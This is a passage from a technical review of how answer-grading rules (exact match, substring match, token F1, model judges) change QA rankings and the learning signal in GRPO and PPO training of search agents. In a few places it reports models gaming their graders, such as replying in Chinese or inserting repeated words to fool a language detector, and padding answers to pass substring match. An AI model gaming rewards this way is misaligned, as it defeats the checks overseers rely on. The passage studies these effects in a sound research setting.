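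The judge could also be at fault. It was told to accept an answer only if it "fully aligns with the meaning and key information" of the reference, and a strict reading might exclude a correct answer surrounded by other material. *VeriWeb* (2025), a test of web-browsing agents, found some evidence of this. GPT-5 gave one model's answers an average score about 5% lower than another judge did, apparently because it often rejected correct answers mixed with irrelevant content. But a penalty of that size is far too small to explain the result on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and a general bias against long answers doesn't fit the gain on MuSiQue.

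Some outputs may never have reached an answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, IRCoT scored 40.6% under both rules and plain generation scored 72.4%. Random guessing would get about half right, so many of IRCoT's outputs probably lacked a usable yes or no. An unfinished chain of reasoning can still contain the reference answer, but the judge would be right to reject it.

The published totals can't show how much each of these causes contributed. A person would have to read the 189 or more disputed answers to find out. It is also unclear which model graded the answers, because Sun and colleagues name GPT-4o, while Song and colleagues report identical numbers and name GPT-4o-mini.

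Separate runs of IRCoT support the idea that its answers are long. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) graded it by exact match and by a judge. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, IRCoT trailed plain generation by 13.7 points under exact match, but by only 0.2 under the judge. Long answers would make IRCoT look worse under exact match than under the judge, as in this study, and better under substring match, as in the other.

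### When two systems swap places

False positives raise a rule's score above the true accuracy, and false negatives lower it. With everything expressed as a percentage of all questions:

score = accuracy + wrong answers accepted − correct answers rejected

Call the last two terms together the rule's error for that system. The error is positive if the rule flatters the system and negative if it understates its accuracy. Suppose system A is more accurate than system B. B still gets the higher score if

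error for B − error for A > accuracy of A − accuracy of B

Two systems swap ranks when the difference in how the rule treats their answers is larger than the difference in how often they are right. With short-answer questions, the first difference depends largely on how each system phrases its answers.

Here is an invented example with three systems and 100 questions. In the last column, the number after the plus sign is how many wrong answers substring match accepted.

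| System | Style | Correct answers | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full sentences, some bare names | 70 | 35 | 66 + 3 = 69 |
| B | Bare names | 60 | 54 | 55 + 0 = 55 |
| C | Long discussions of several candidates | 50 | 5 | 48 + 25 = 73 |

A is the most accurate, but B ranks first by exact match and C ranks first by substring match. Exact match understates A's accuracy by 35 points and B's by 6, and that 29-point difference outweighs A's ten-point lead over B. Substring match understates A's accuracy by one point and overstates C's by 23, which is just enough to overcome A's 20-point lead over C.

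In their audit, Kamalloo and colleagues found a real case like that of A and B. InstructGPT with 64 examples scored below DPR and three other systems by exact match, but above all four when humans graded the answers.

Grading errors that occur at the same rates for every system narrow the gaps between scores without changing the ranking. At roughly EVOUNA's pooled error rates for Natural Questions, a ten-point lead in accuracy becomes a 7.6-point lead in score.

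The same arithmetic works for two imperfect rules even when the true accuracy is unknown. By substring match, IRCoT leads plain generation by 11.0 points on HotpotQA. Switching to the judge lowers IRCoT's score by 12.6 points and raises plain generation's by 8.0. That 20.6-point shift leaves IRCoT 9.6 points behind. The calculation accounts for the reversal but doesn't show which rule is right.

### How often rankings change

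Several papers from 2025 and 2026 publish two or more scores for the same systems, so we can count how many pairs of systems change order from one score to another. The smallest comparison, in *ReCoQA* (2026), tests four models on real-estate questions. The largest share of pairs changes order in Huang and colleagues' comparison of agent memory methods. The counts below treat ties as unchanged, and those for Song and colleagues cover only the methods that use GPT-4o-mini.

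| Source | Rules compared | What was ranked | Pairs that swapped | Changes of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReCoQA* | Exact match, judge | 4 models, 1 dataset | 0 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact match, judge | 6 systems, 4 datasets, 2 model sizes | 4 of 120 (3%) | 0 of 8 |
| Du and colleagues | Substring match, judge | 10 systems, 3 datasets, 2 models | 30 of 270 (11%) | 1 of 6 |
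| Song and colleagues | Substring match, judge | 13 methods, 4 datasets | 57 of 312 (18%) | 0 of 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Exact match, judge | 9 or 10 memory methods, 3 models | 59 of 126 (47%) | 3 of 3 |

Rankings usually hold when one system is far ahead. The ReSearch models lead the older methods by wide margins under both rules, and all four swaps in that paper are between IRCoT and one of the two simplest baselines. IRCoT is also involved in 28 of the 57 swaps in R1-Searcher. Without it, the proportion of swaps there falls to 11%, the same as in A-RAG. A²Search's 7-billion-parameter model also kept its lead of about two points over ReSearch-32B when a judge replaced exact match.

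Rankings are less secure when scores are close. With GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, Du and colleagues' own system beats a rival called HippoRAG2 by 74.0 to 69.7 under substring match, but loses by 77.1 to 80.7 under the judge. The rule also affects whether a part of their system appears useful. Removing the tool that reads whole passages lowers the judge score on MuSiQue from 74.1 to 73.6, but raises the substring score from 65.3 to 67.0.

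Rankings change most in the results from Huang and colleagues, who tested methods on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Between exact match and the judge, 47% of pairs of methods swapped order, close to the half expected if the two rankings were unrelated. A method that stores memories as a graph of people, things and relations ranks first by the judge with all three models, but sixth of ten, eighth of ten and eighth of nine by exact match. Chance accounts for only some of the swaps. Huang and colleagues found that repeated runs changed scores by at most two points, and in 37 of the 59 swaps the two methods differ by more than that under both rules.

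LoCoMo is especially sensitive to phrasing. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on it with three answering prompts and changed nothing else. Token F1 was 18.7% with the first prompt, 36.1% with the second and 52.9% with the third, which asked for terse answers. The researchers attribute the entire difference to answer length. By comparison, only 18 points separate the best and worst of the eight leading methods when Huang and colleagues use a judge with their smallest model. They used the same prompt for every method, but the material each method retrieves could still affect how the model phrases its answers.

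Switching from substring match to a judge can also change which method ranks first in a memory test. In one MemoryAgentBench task, the agent learns to sort messages into numbered categories. With the smallest model, a method that stores reusable skills scores 96% by substring match and 56% by the judge. A method that stores short summaries scores 84% and 64%, so it ranks first under the judge.

Two rules can produce similar totals and still disagree about individual answers. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, the tested system scores 49.1% on MuSiQue under substring match and 50.2% under the judge. But the judge's score is 6.6 points higher on questions that require three facts and 3.0 points lower on those that require four. In *ReCoQA*, scores under exact match and the judge never differ by more than about 0.3 points, yet the researchers found that the judge rejected correct lists whose items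 were in a different order and accepted lists of items where the question asked for a number. They concluded that exact match was more reliable for their data, which calls for precise values.

Changing the judge usually matters less than replacing string matching with a judge. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) regraded 3,384 saved answers from web-browsing agents with three other judges, and overall accuracy moved by at most 0.80 points. In *VeriWeb*, two judges ranked four models in the same order, even though one graded the model with the noisiest answers more harshly.

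## Why does a strict reward give a model little to learn from?

GRPO trains a model using differences in reward between its answers to the same question. If exact match gives every answer a zero, the model learns nothing from that question, even if some of the answers were right. This happens often when the model is weak, and even more often when exact match rejects correct answers.

### From rewards to advantages

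For each question, GRPO samples a group of *G* rollouts and gives rollout *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. It then computes an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that rollout or away from it:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the *G* rewards in the group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

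If every rollout in the group gets the same reward, each *r*ᵢ equals the mean and each numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the rewards for that question have no effect on the model. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call such a group a silent group. Here, a useful group is one whose rewards differ.

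Suppose that one rollout in five gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.2. One reward is 0.8 away from it and four are 0.2 away, so the average squared distance is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04)/5 = 0.16, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2.0, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. (Some software divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G* when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 1.79 and −0.45.)

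| Rewarded rollouts out of 5 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.82 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.22 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column also measures how much the model can learn from the group. Bay and Yearick prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one group equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favors the rewarded rollouts and the average direction that favors the others. A group with one success in five therefore produces almost as large an update as a group with two, but a group with no successes produces none because its standard deviation is zero.

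If exact match wrongly rejects one of two correct answers in a group of five, that answer's advantage falls from 1.22 to −0.5, the same as for the three wrong answers. If it rejects the only correct answer in the group, all five advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### How often a group is useful

Let *p* be the chance that a rollout earns a reward of 1. The chance that all *G* rollouts earn it is *p*^*G*, and the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^*G*. A group is useful in every other case:

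chance of a useful group = 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

If a rule never accepts a wrong answer, *p* is the chance that the rollout is correct multiplied by the share of correct answers that the rule accepts. The chance of being correct depends on the model and the question, and the share accepted depends on the rule and how the model words its answers. The table shows a model that is right 10% of the time.

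| Correct answers the rule recognises | *p* | *G* = 5 | *G* = 8 | *G* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05 | 23% | 34% | 56% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 38% | 53% | 78% |
| All | 0.10 | 41% | 57% | 81% |

With groups of five, about 23% of groups are useful if the rule accepts half of the correct answers, and about 38% are useful if it accepts 90%. When successes are rare, the chance of a useful group is roughly *G* × *p*, so halving the share of correct answers accepted reduces that chance about as much as halving the group size. In this example, raising the share from half to 90% helps about as much as increasing the number of rollouts per question from five to nine.

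The effect reverses for a strong model. If the model is right 95% of the time and the rule accepts every correct answer, only 23% of groups of five are useful, because in most groups all five answers are correct. A rule that accepts only half of the correct answers raises that to 94%. But the rewards in most of those groups differ because of wording, so the extra training mainly teaches the model how answers are worded in the dataset.

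### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that the rollouts in a group are independent and equally likely to earn a reward. This is reasonable for one question at one moment in training, since the same model produces them all. Applying the formula to an average *p* over a whole dataset is riskier because questions differ in difficulty.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that differences in difficulty between questions can only make silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, more common than the average success rate suggests. Suppose a model gets one question in five right half the time and never gets the others right. Its average success rate is 10%, but only 19% of groups of five attempts are useful, compared with 41% if every question had a 10% chance of success. For Qwen3.5-9B at the start of training on GSM8K,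 a set of grade-school maths problems, the average success rate implied that 56% of groups of two would be silent. The measured share was 90%, since the model failed every attempt at 57.5% of the questions and succeeded on every attempt at 22.5%.

The rule also misses a larger share of correct answers on some questions than on others. If the reference list for a question lacks the name that the model always uses, the rule marks all of the model's correct answers to that question wrong, and sampling a larger group doesn't help. The model would first have to produce a listed name by chance.

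The calculation also leaves out false positives. Suppose a lenient rule recognises 90% of correct answers but also accepts 4% of wrong ones. With a model that is right 10% of the time, *p* rises from 0.09 to 0.126, and useful groups of five rise from 38% to 49%. But 29% of the rewards now go to wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a better measure of what the rewards teach, the difference between the average advantage of a correct rollout and that of a wrong one:

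difference = (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate) / std

The standard deviation here is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), its value in a large group. The difference is 2.3 for a rule that recognises half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and 2.6 for the lenient rule. Without false positives, the lenient rule's difference would be 3.1. If the two error rates add up to more than 1, the difference is negative and training makes the model worse. The formula treats errors as random, so it doesn't cover a model that learns to give answers that the rule misgrades.

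Silent groups are common in practice, even where grading is fairly easy. Bay and Yearick used published results in which Llama-3.1-8B attempted each of 215,608 maths problems 64 times. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, and that groups of 64 would be silent for 17% of the problems. The share can rise much higher during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that, for models given too much supervised training before reinforcement learning, 85% of groups were silent at the worst point. It also derives that most groups of five are silent when the success rate is below about 13%.

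### What partial credit changes

Token F1 gives different rewards to answers that all score zero under exact match. Here is one possible group of five answers to the *Frankenstein* question, again with "Mary Shelley" as the only reference.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Advantage | Token F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| The novel was written by Mary Shelley | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
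| Percy Shelley | No | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Lord Byron | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Bram Stoker | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |

Under exact match, the model learns nothing from this group. Under F1, most of what it learns is sensible, because the best answer gets the largest advantage and the two answers naming unrelated writers get negative ones. But training also makes the wrong answer "Percy Shelley" more likely, by as much as it does the correct sentence.

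Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. Suppose the reference is "University of Vienna", one rollout answers "Battle of Britain", and the other four share no word with the reference. The shared "of" gives the wrong answer an F1 of 0.33. Its advantage is 2.0, the same as a perfect answer would get in its place, because the division cancels out the size of the reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so a small reward gives a small advantage.

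Even so, a flawed reward can be more useful than one that is always zero. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions from stored conversations, using groups of four, the most that would fit on their single graphics processor. With exact match as the reward, the answer score stayed at zero for several hundred steps, and the model could earn only a small bonus for correct formatting. After they switched to token F1, the average answer reward was 0.23 by the fifth step, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

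He and colleagues attribute the failure to small groups and suggest that groups of about 128, which earlier work on memory agents had used, would usually contain an exact match. Their own result makes that doubtful. Several hundred steps involve at least a thousand rollouts, and none earned a reward, so the chance that any one rollout would earn a reward was probably below 0.3%. At that rate, even a group of 128 would contain an exact match at most a third of the time.

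A strict reward gives a model little to learn from at least partly because it can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. One of the paper's example questions asks which music service the user has been using, and the reference is "Spotify". A trained model replied that the user had been "using Spotify lately to listen to indie and alternative rock music". The full reply is correct and would pass substring match, but it fails exact match and gets an F1 of only 0.13. In this case the model loses the reward despite answering correctly, so shorter answers or a looser match might have helped as much as partial credit. Switching to F1 didn't lead to large gains. The best of three training mixtures raised the F1 score on LoCoMo from 0.119 to 0.131.

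### The Leiden experiment

The most direct test of a strict reward on a small model comes from Leiden University. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia and answer questions from MuSiQue. They used GRPO with five rollouts per question and 64 questions per step, and changed only the reward:

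- Exact match, the reward in an earlier recipe called Search-R1.
- Token F1.
- Token F1 with a floor. An answer with an F1 of zero earns 0.1 if the rollout has the right format. This is essentially the reward that ReSearch uses.

The researchers trained a model with each reward three times, using random seeds 42, 43 and 44. Runs with the same seed saw the questions in the same order. Every ten steps, they tested the model on 51,713 questions from the seven usual datasets and averaged the seven scores. The runs had different lengths, so the main comparison uses each run's best average score in the first 180 steps, a little over half of one pass through the training questions.

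| Reward in training | EM, seed 42 | EM, seed 43 | EM, seed 44 | Mean EM | Mean F1 | Mean substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Token F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Token F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.3 |
| No training | – | – | – | 9.2 | 12.3 | 14.6 |

All nine runs improved greatly on the untrained model, so exact match gave the model something to learn from. But the models trained on exact match came last with every seed, and on average came last under all three grading rules, including exact match itself. The two F1 rewards are too close to rank, with the one with a floor slightly ahead on exact match and slightly behind on the other two measures.

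Training on exact match seems to have taught the models to keep to the dataset's wording. Their average exact-match score is 90% of their substring score, compared with 82% for the models trained on plain F1. They did worse than the F1 models because fewer of their answers contained the reference.

### Unfinished answers

Much of that loss came from rollouts that never produced an answer. On the four multi-hop datasets, 22.8% of rollouts from the exact-match models ran out of turns or ended without a readable answer, compared with 12.7% for token F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among completed rollouts with two searches, where all three kinds of model did best, the exact-match models were the most accurate, at 38.6% against 37.8% and 34.1%. That comparison may be biased in their favor, because the questions they failed to finish were probably harder than average.

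The order of the abort rates follows from how each reward scores a completed wrong answer. At the start of training, 72% to 75% of rollouts gave no valid answer, usually because they hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. If four rollouts in a group hit the limit and the fifth gives a wrong answer in the right format, all five get zero under exact match. Under F1, the fifth gets credit only if it shares a word with the reference. With the floor, it gets at least 0.1, and thus an advantage of 2.0 for having finished. By the end of training, about 1% of rollouts still hit the limit in the runs with either F1 reward, compared with 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% in the three exact-match runs.

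So partial credit may have helped mainly by teaching the model to stop searching and answer, and much less by teaching it which wrong answers are nearly right. But answering more often adds little accuracy on its own. With seed 42, the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2% but raised exact match by only 0.9 points.

Jayadas and colleagues think the exact-match models did worse because in too many groups every answer got the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. They didn't log the variation in rewards within each group, so they can't test this directly, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Near the start of training, 4.5% to 4.8% of rollouts were exact matches, so at most about 21% of groups of five would have been useful, or about 13 of the 64 questions in each step. The exact-match rate later peaked between 20% and 22%, which would make up to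 70% of groups useful. The true shares must be lower, since some questions are much harder than others.

Two logged quantities fit the explanation. The gradient norm, which measures the size of each update before the learning rate scales it, was lowest for exact match with every seed. In two of the three exact-match runs, the model's choice of words stayed about as unpredictable as at the start, while it became more predictable in five of the six F1 runs. Neither observation is decisive, because the runs differed in other ways, such as the length of their rollouts. But gradients exploded in none of the nine runs, which counts against instability as the cause.

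### How firm is the result?

Three seeds allow a simple exact test. If the reward made no difference, each of the three rewards would have a one-in-three chance of coming last with any seed. The chance that exact match would come last with all three seeds is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 0.037. The researchers designed the experiment to test exact match, which supports using this figure, but they hadn't registered a prediction that it would lose. A two-sided version of the test gives 0.074. The chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 0.111.

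The result also depends on when the comparison stops. The seed 44 runs lasted a full pass through the data, and the exact-match model rose from 24.9% in the first 180 steps to 31.8% by step 310. That was higher than F1 with the floor (30.9%) but still lower than plain F1 (35.2%). Jayadas and colleagues therefore can't rule out that exact match is just slower to start.

They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report scores, which inflates every score and may inflate some more than others. They think only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match with seed 44 is clearly larger than this effect. The other two gaps are 1.2 and 1.9 points.

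These results come from one small model and one training set, and some comparisons on larger models disagree with them. Groups of more than five might also have helped exact match as much as changing the reward did. No person or model judge graded the answers, so the experiment can't show how many of the zeros under exact match were false negatives rather than real mistakes.

### Do false negatives only slow training down?

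The best measurements of how false negatives affect training come from mathematics, where rules compare formulas as well as strings. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 226,000 answers that a widely used rule had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard questions with eight rollouts each. Early in training, the rule marked all eight rollouts wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for 35%. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the rule gave every rollout a zero even though at least one was right.

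To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to recheck whatever the rule rejects, which added a 6% overhead to training. Accuracy rose faster, and the final average over four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for a version specialised in mathematics. Most of the gain came from a test they had built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the three standard tests, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +4.8 points. The training questions were also known to produce false negatives, so the gain from training on a typical dataset would probably be smaller.

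*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a milder case on another set of maths problems, where model-based graders recognised 92% of correct answers and rules recognised 84%. If a model were right 10% of the time, switching from rules to model-based graders would raise the share of useful groups of five from about 36% to 38%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added grading errors to see how they affected the outcome of training. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always determine the right answer. When the grader rejected 20% or 50% of correct answers at random, training took longer but reached a similar final accuracy. The same happened when it rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting, because the models learned to avoid the formatting and then improved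 as usual. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm in these experiments.

The most extreme grader rejected every correct answer written in English. It gave almost no rewards at first, but both models eventually improved. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

These models recovered because they could find another form of the answer that the grader would accept. In question answering, a model can do the same by giving only a name instead of a full sentence. But it has no general way to learn that one dataset entry lists "Koh Phi Phi" and omits "Phuket". Egashira and colleagues note a similar exception, which is that a model can't improve at all in a domain where the grader rejects every answer.

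The arithmetic models began with about 20% of their answers correct, whereas under 5% of the Leiden model's early rollouts earned an exact match. With so few rewards at the start, even a delay in learning can use up the whole training budget, and the final score then looks the same as if the model had stopped learning.

### Larger groups and filtered questions

The formula suggests using larger groups, and Nie and colleagues report a large gain from doing so. With groups of four, 200 steps of training raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to only 28.4%, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, accuracy reached 81.7%, also averaged over seven runs. In one of the runs with groups of four, 69% of the groups gave no learning signal.

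Fewer silent groups can't easily explain a jump that large. The larger groups also doubled the number of rollouts per question, and the two set-ups used different limits on answer length. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test, but it solved 81.4% of a sample of 200 questions when it could write up to 512 tokens and its answers were sampled at random. It could evidently do most of the arithmetic already. Training probably taught it to reach a readable answer within the length limit, much as partial credit seems to have done in Leiden.

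Training on questions the model rarely gets right takes more rollouts, and so more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question the model gets right half the time needs 11 rollouts to give 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while a question it gets right 5% of the time needs 69.

Another approach is to discard silent groups and draw new questions until the batch is full. The best-known version is dynamic sampling. With a 5% chance of reward and groups of five, one useful group takes about 22 rollouts on average. If the rule accepted 90% of correct answers instead of half, it would take about 13. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this method learned fastest but generated 3.5 times as many samples. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this waste by predicting each question's difficulty before generating any rollouts and keeping only questions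 of intermediate difficulty.

Filtering with a strict rule removes questions that the model answers correctly in words the rule rejects, along with questions it always gets wrong. Xu and colleagues found signs that this matters. A model trained on questions with easily checked answers scored 53.0% on their hard-to-check test, while one trained with the same rule on harder-to-check questions scored 58.6%. The two training sets also differed in other ways.

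Nie and colleagues also tried to learn from groups whose rollouts all get the same reward by replacing the group average with a fixed standard. Every rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +1 and every other rollout gets −1. With groups of four, this reached 73.8% on GSM8K, but with groups of eight on a harder maths test it scored 29.3%, slightly below the usual method's 32.3%. The fixed standard carries an extra risk for short-answer questions. If all five rollouts in a group give a correct name that is missing from the reference list, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the group, while the fixed standard trains the model to avoid all five answers.

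### Rewards for intermediate steps

A failed rollout may contain good searches, and a negative advantage discourages those along with the wrong answer. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) links a persistent excess of negative advantages to training collapse in search agents, and proposes softer penalties for rollouts whose intermediate steps were sound.

Another option is to reward the search itself. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter agent trained only on exact match skipped searching, repeated queries or wrote invalid ones in 23.4% of its rollouts. After their two-stage training, which first rewards the agent for retrieving a document that contains the reference, the figure was 7.0%. The agent also retrieved the reference for 64.5% of questions, up from 59.5%.

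The extra computation needed for more detailed rewards can outweigh their benefit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward that scores each reasoning step by generating several continuations from it. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method beat ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated, and with equal amounts of text the method finished 14.3 points behind.

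Token F1 doesn't have that drawback because it needs no extra text. In the same experiments, however, the gains from step-by-step rewards came early in training, and ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate scored within half a point of the step-by-step method. Jayadas and colleagues used one learning rate for all nine runs, and the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients, so a higher rate might have closed part of their gap with token F1.

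## Which answer reward trains the better model?

Experiments on larger models have produced conflicting results about whether exact match or token F1 is the better reward. Jayadas and colleagues got better results with F1 on a 0.8-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, F1 did better in one study, by a much wider margin, but exact match did better in two others. The studies also used different training algorithms, prompts and questions, which can change a model's score at least as much as the rule used to grade its answers.

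### The R1-Searcher comparison

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, a model without instruction training, separately with each of three answer rewards. They first rewarded the model only for searching and following the required format, then introduced the answer reward in a second stage. The training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so Bamboogle was the only test set from a dataset not used in training. The table gives exact-match and substring scores in percent.

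| Reward in training | HotpotQA, EM | HotpotQA, substring | 2Wiki, EM | 2Wiki, substring | Bamboogle, EM | Bamboogle, substring | Average substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 | 62.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Substring match | 53.4 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 46.4 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Token F1 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The model trained on F1 leads the model trained on exact match by an average of 20.9 points, which the paper reports as a 52.6% improvement. But about 95% of that gap comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, the exact-match model trails the F1 model by only 3.4 points when graded by substring match, and it beats the model trained on substring match when graded by exact match.

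The exact-match model's 2WikiMultiHopQA result looks more like a failed run than a slightly worse model. The model scored 29.0% by substring match, below the 32.6% that Llama-3.1-8B scored in the same paper with no search and no further training. When the exact-match model failed, it must usually have named something entirely different or given no answer. Its exact-match score was also 29.0%, so extra words around a correct answer can't explain the failures. Its token F1 was 30.0%, so the 71% of answers that failed exact match had an average F1 of only about 1.4%, compared with about 32% for its failed answers on HotpotQA.

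Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. They also report that the exact-match model wrote shorter responses during training. If it also searched less, it would do badly on questions that need a chain of lookups, but the test scores can't confirm this.

The rewards also had different ranges. An answer earned +1 or −1 under exact match and substring match, and between 0 and 1 under F1. A badly formatted output lost 2 points under all three. The difference between a right and a wrong answer was as large as the format penalty under the two matching rules, and half as large under F1. This complicates the comparison with F1, but it can't explain why exact match did so badly, because the substring reward had the same range and the model trained with it scored 59.5%.

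Substring match and F1 are too close to rank. F1 leads by 1.1 points on average, but substring match leads on Bamboogle by 1.6 points, or two questions out of 125. For comparison, what appears to be the same Llama model scores 61.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in one of the paper's tables and 59.4% in another. No whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 61.5%, so the two scores probably come from test samples of different sizes.

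Training on substring match affected the form of the answers. On HotpotQA, the substring-trained model's substring score is 11.6 points higher than its exact-match score, compared with 7.4 points for the F1 model. The gap didn't widen on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Song and colleagues also noticed that models trained on substring match often wrote long responses with the right answer somewhere among irrelevant material, one of the problems that led them to tighten their formatting rules.

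### When a model stops answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that F1 was the worse reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested them on the usual seven datasets. Their prompt tells the model to search or answer directly, without writing out its reasoning first. They compared exact match, plain F1, and F1 with two small penalties:

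reward = F1 − 0.1 (if the model never searched) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer)

The scores below are averages over the seven datasets, in percent.

| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

At both model sizes, training on plain F1 produced a lower F1 score than training on exact match. The 7B model's largest loss under exact match was 7.8 points, on Bamboogle, but that sample is small, since the scores of 37.5% and 45.3% fit 24 and 29 correct answers out of 64.

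The F1 models did worse because they often gave no answer, which Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance. During training, their overall score dropped sharply when the share of rollouts with an answer dropped, while accuracy on the questions they answered stayed fairly stable. Early in training, the F1 model's answers were about 18% longer than the exact-match model's, but both were very short, so length can't explain the drop in score.

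The proposed explanation is that the penalties encourage the model to attempt hard questions. Without them, a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the reward does not encourage an attempt.

| Rollout | Token F1 | Token F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Answers correctly without searching | 1 | 0.9 |
| Searches, but the answer shares no word with the reference | 0 | 0 |
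| Searches and gives no answer | 0 | −0.1 |
| Neither searches nor answers | 0 | −0.2 |

This experiment used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus that prediction. If the critic predicts 0.05 for a hard question, then without a penalty for missing answers, a completely wrong answer and a missing answer both get an advantage of −0.05, and training favors neither. The penalty lowers the missing answer's advantage to −0.15, so training favors a wrong answer over no answer.

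This explains why the penalty helps, but not why training collapsed with F1 and not with exact match. Exact match also gives zero to both wrong and missing answers. If anything, F1 gives the model more reason to answer, because a wrong answer can still earn partial credit. Never answering can't earn more than sometimes answering under either reward, so the collapse must come from a problem in the training process.

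A model trained with exact match can also stop answering. This happened in another experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used an older prompt that asks the model to reason before each action. Asked when the first *Curious George* book came out, the model found an article that gave 1941, repeated "1941" many times in its reasoning, and never gave a final answer. Answering 1941 would have earned no reward anyway, because the reference answer is 1939.

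In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the penalised F1 reward beats exact match by 0.7 points at 7B and 2.4 points at 3B. The comparison doesn't include exact match with the same penalties, so the penalties alone might account for both leads.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, nearly provide the missing comparison. They also trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. One version used exact match alone, and the other added a format reward, so that a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2 with the 3B model and 0.4 with the 7B model. The format reward raised the 3B base model's average exact-match score from 30.3% to 38.9%, well above the 32.1% that Xu and colleagues got from penalised F1. It made almost no difference at 7B (43.1% and 43.4%). The two teams used different prompts,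 but exact match can train a good 3B search agent if the reward also encourages the model to finish properly.

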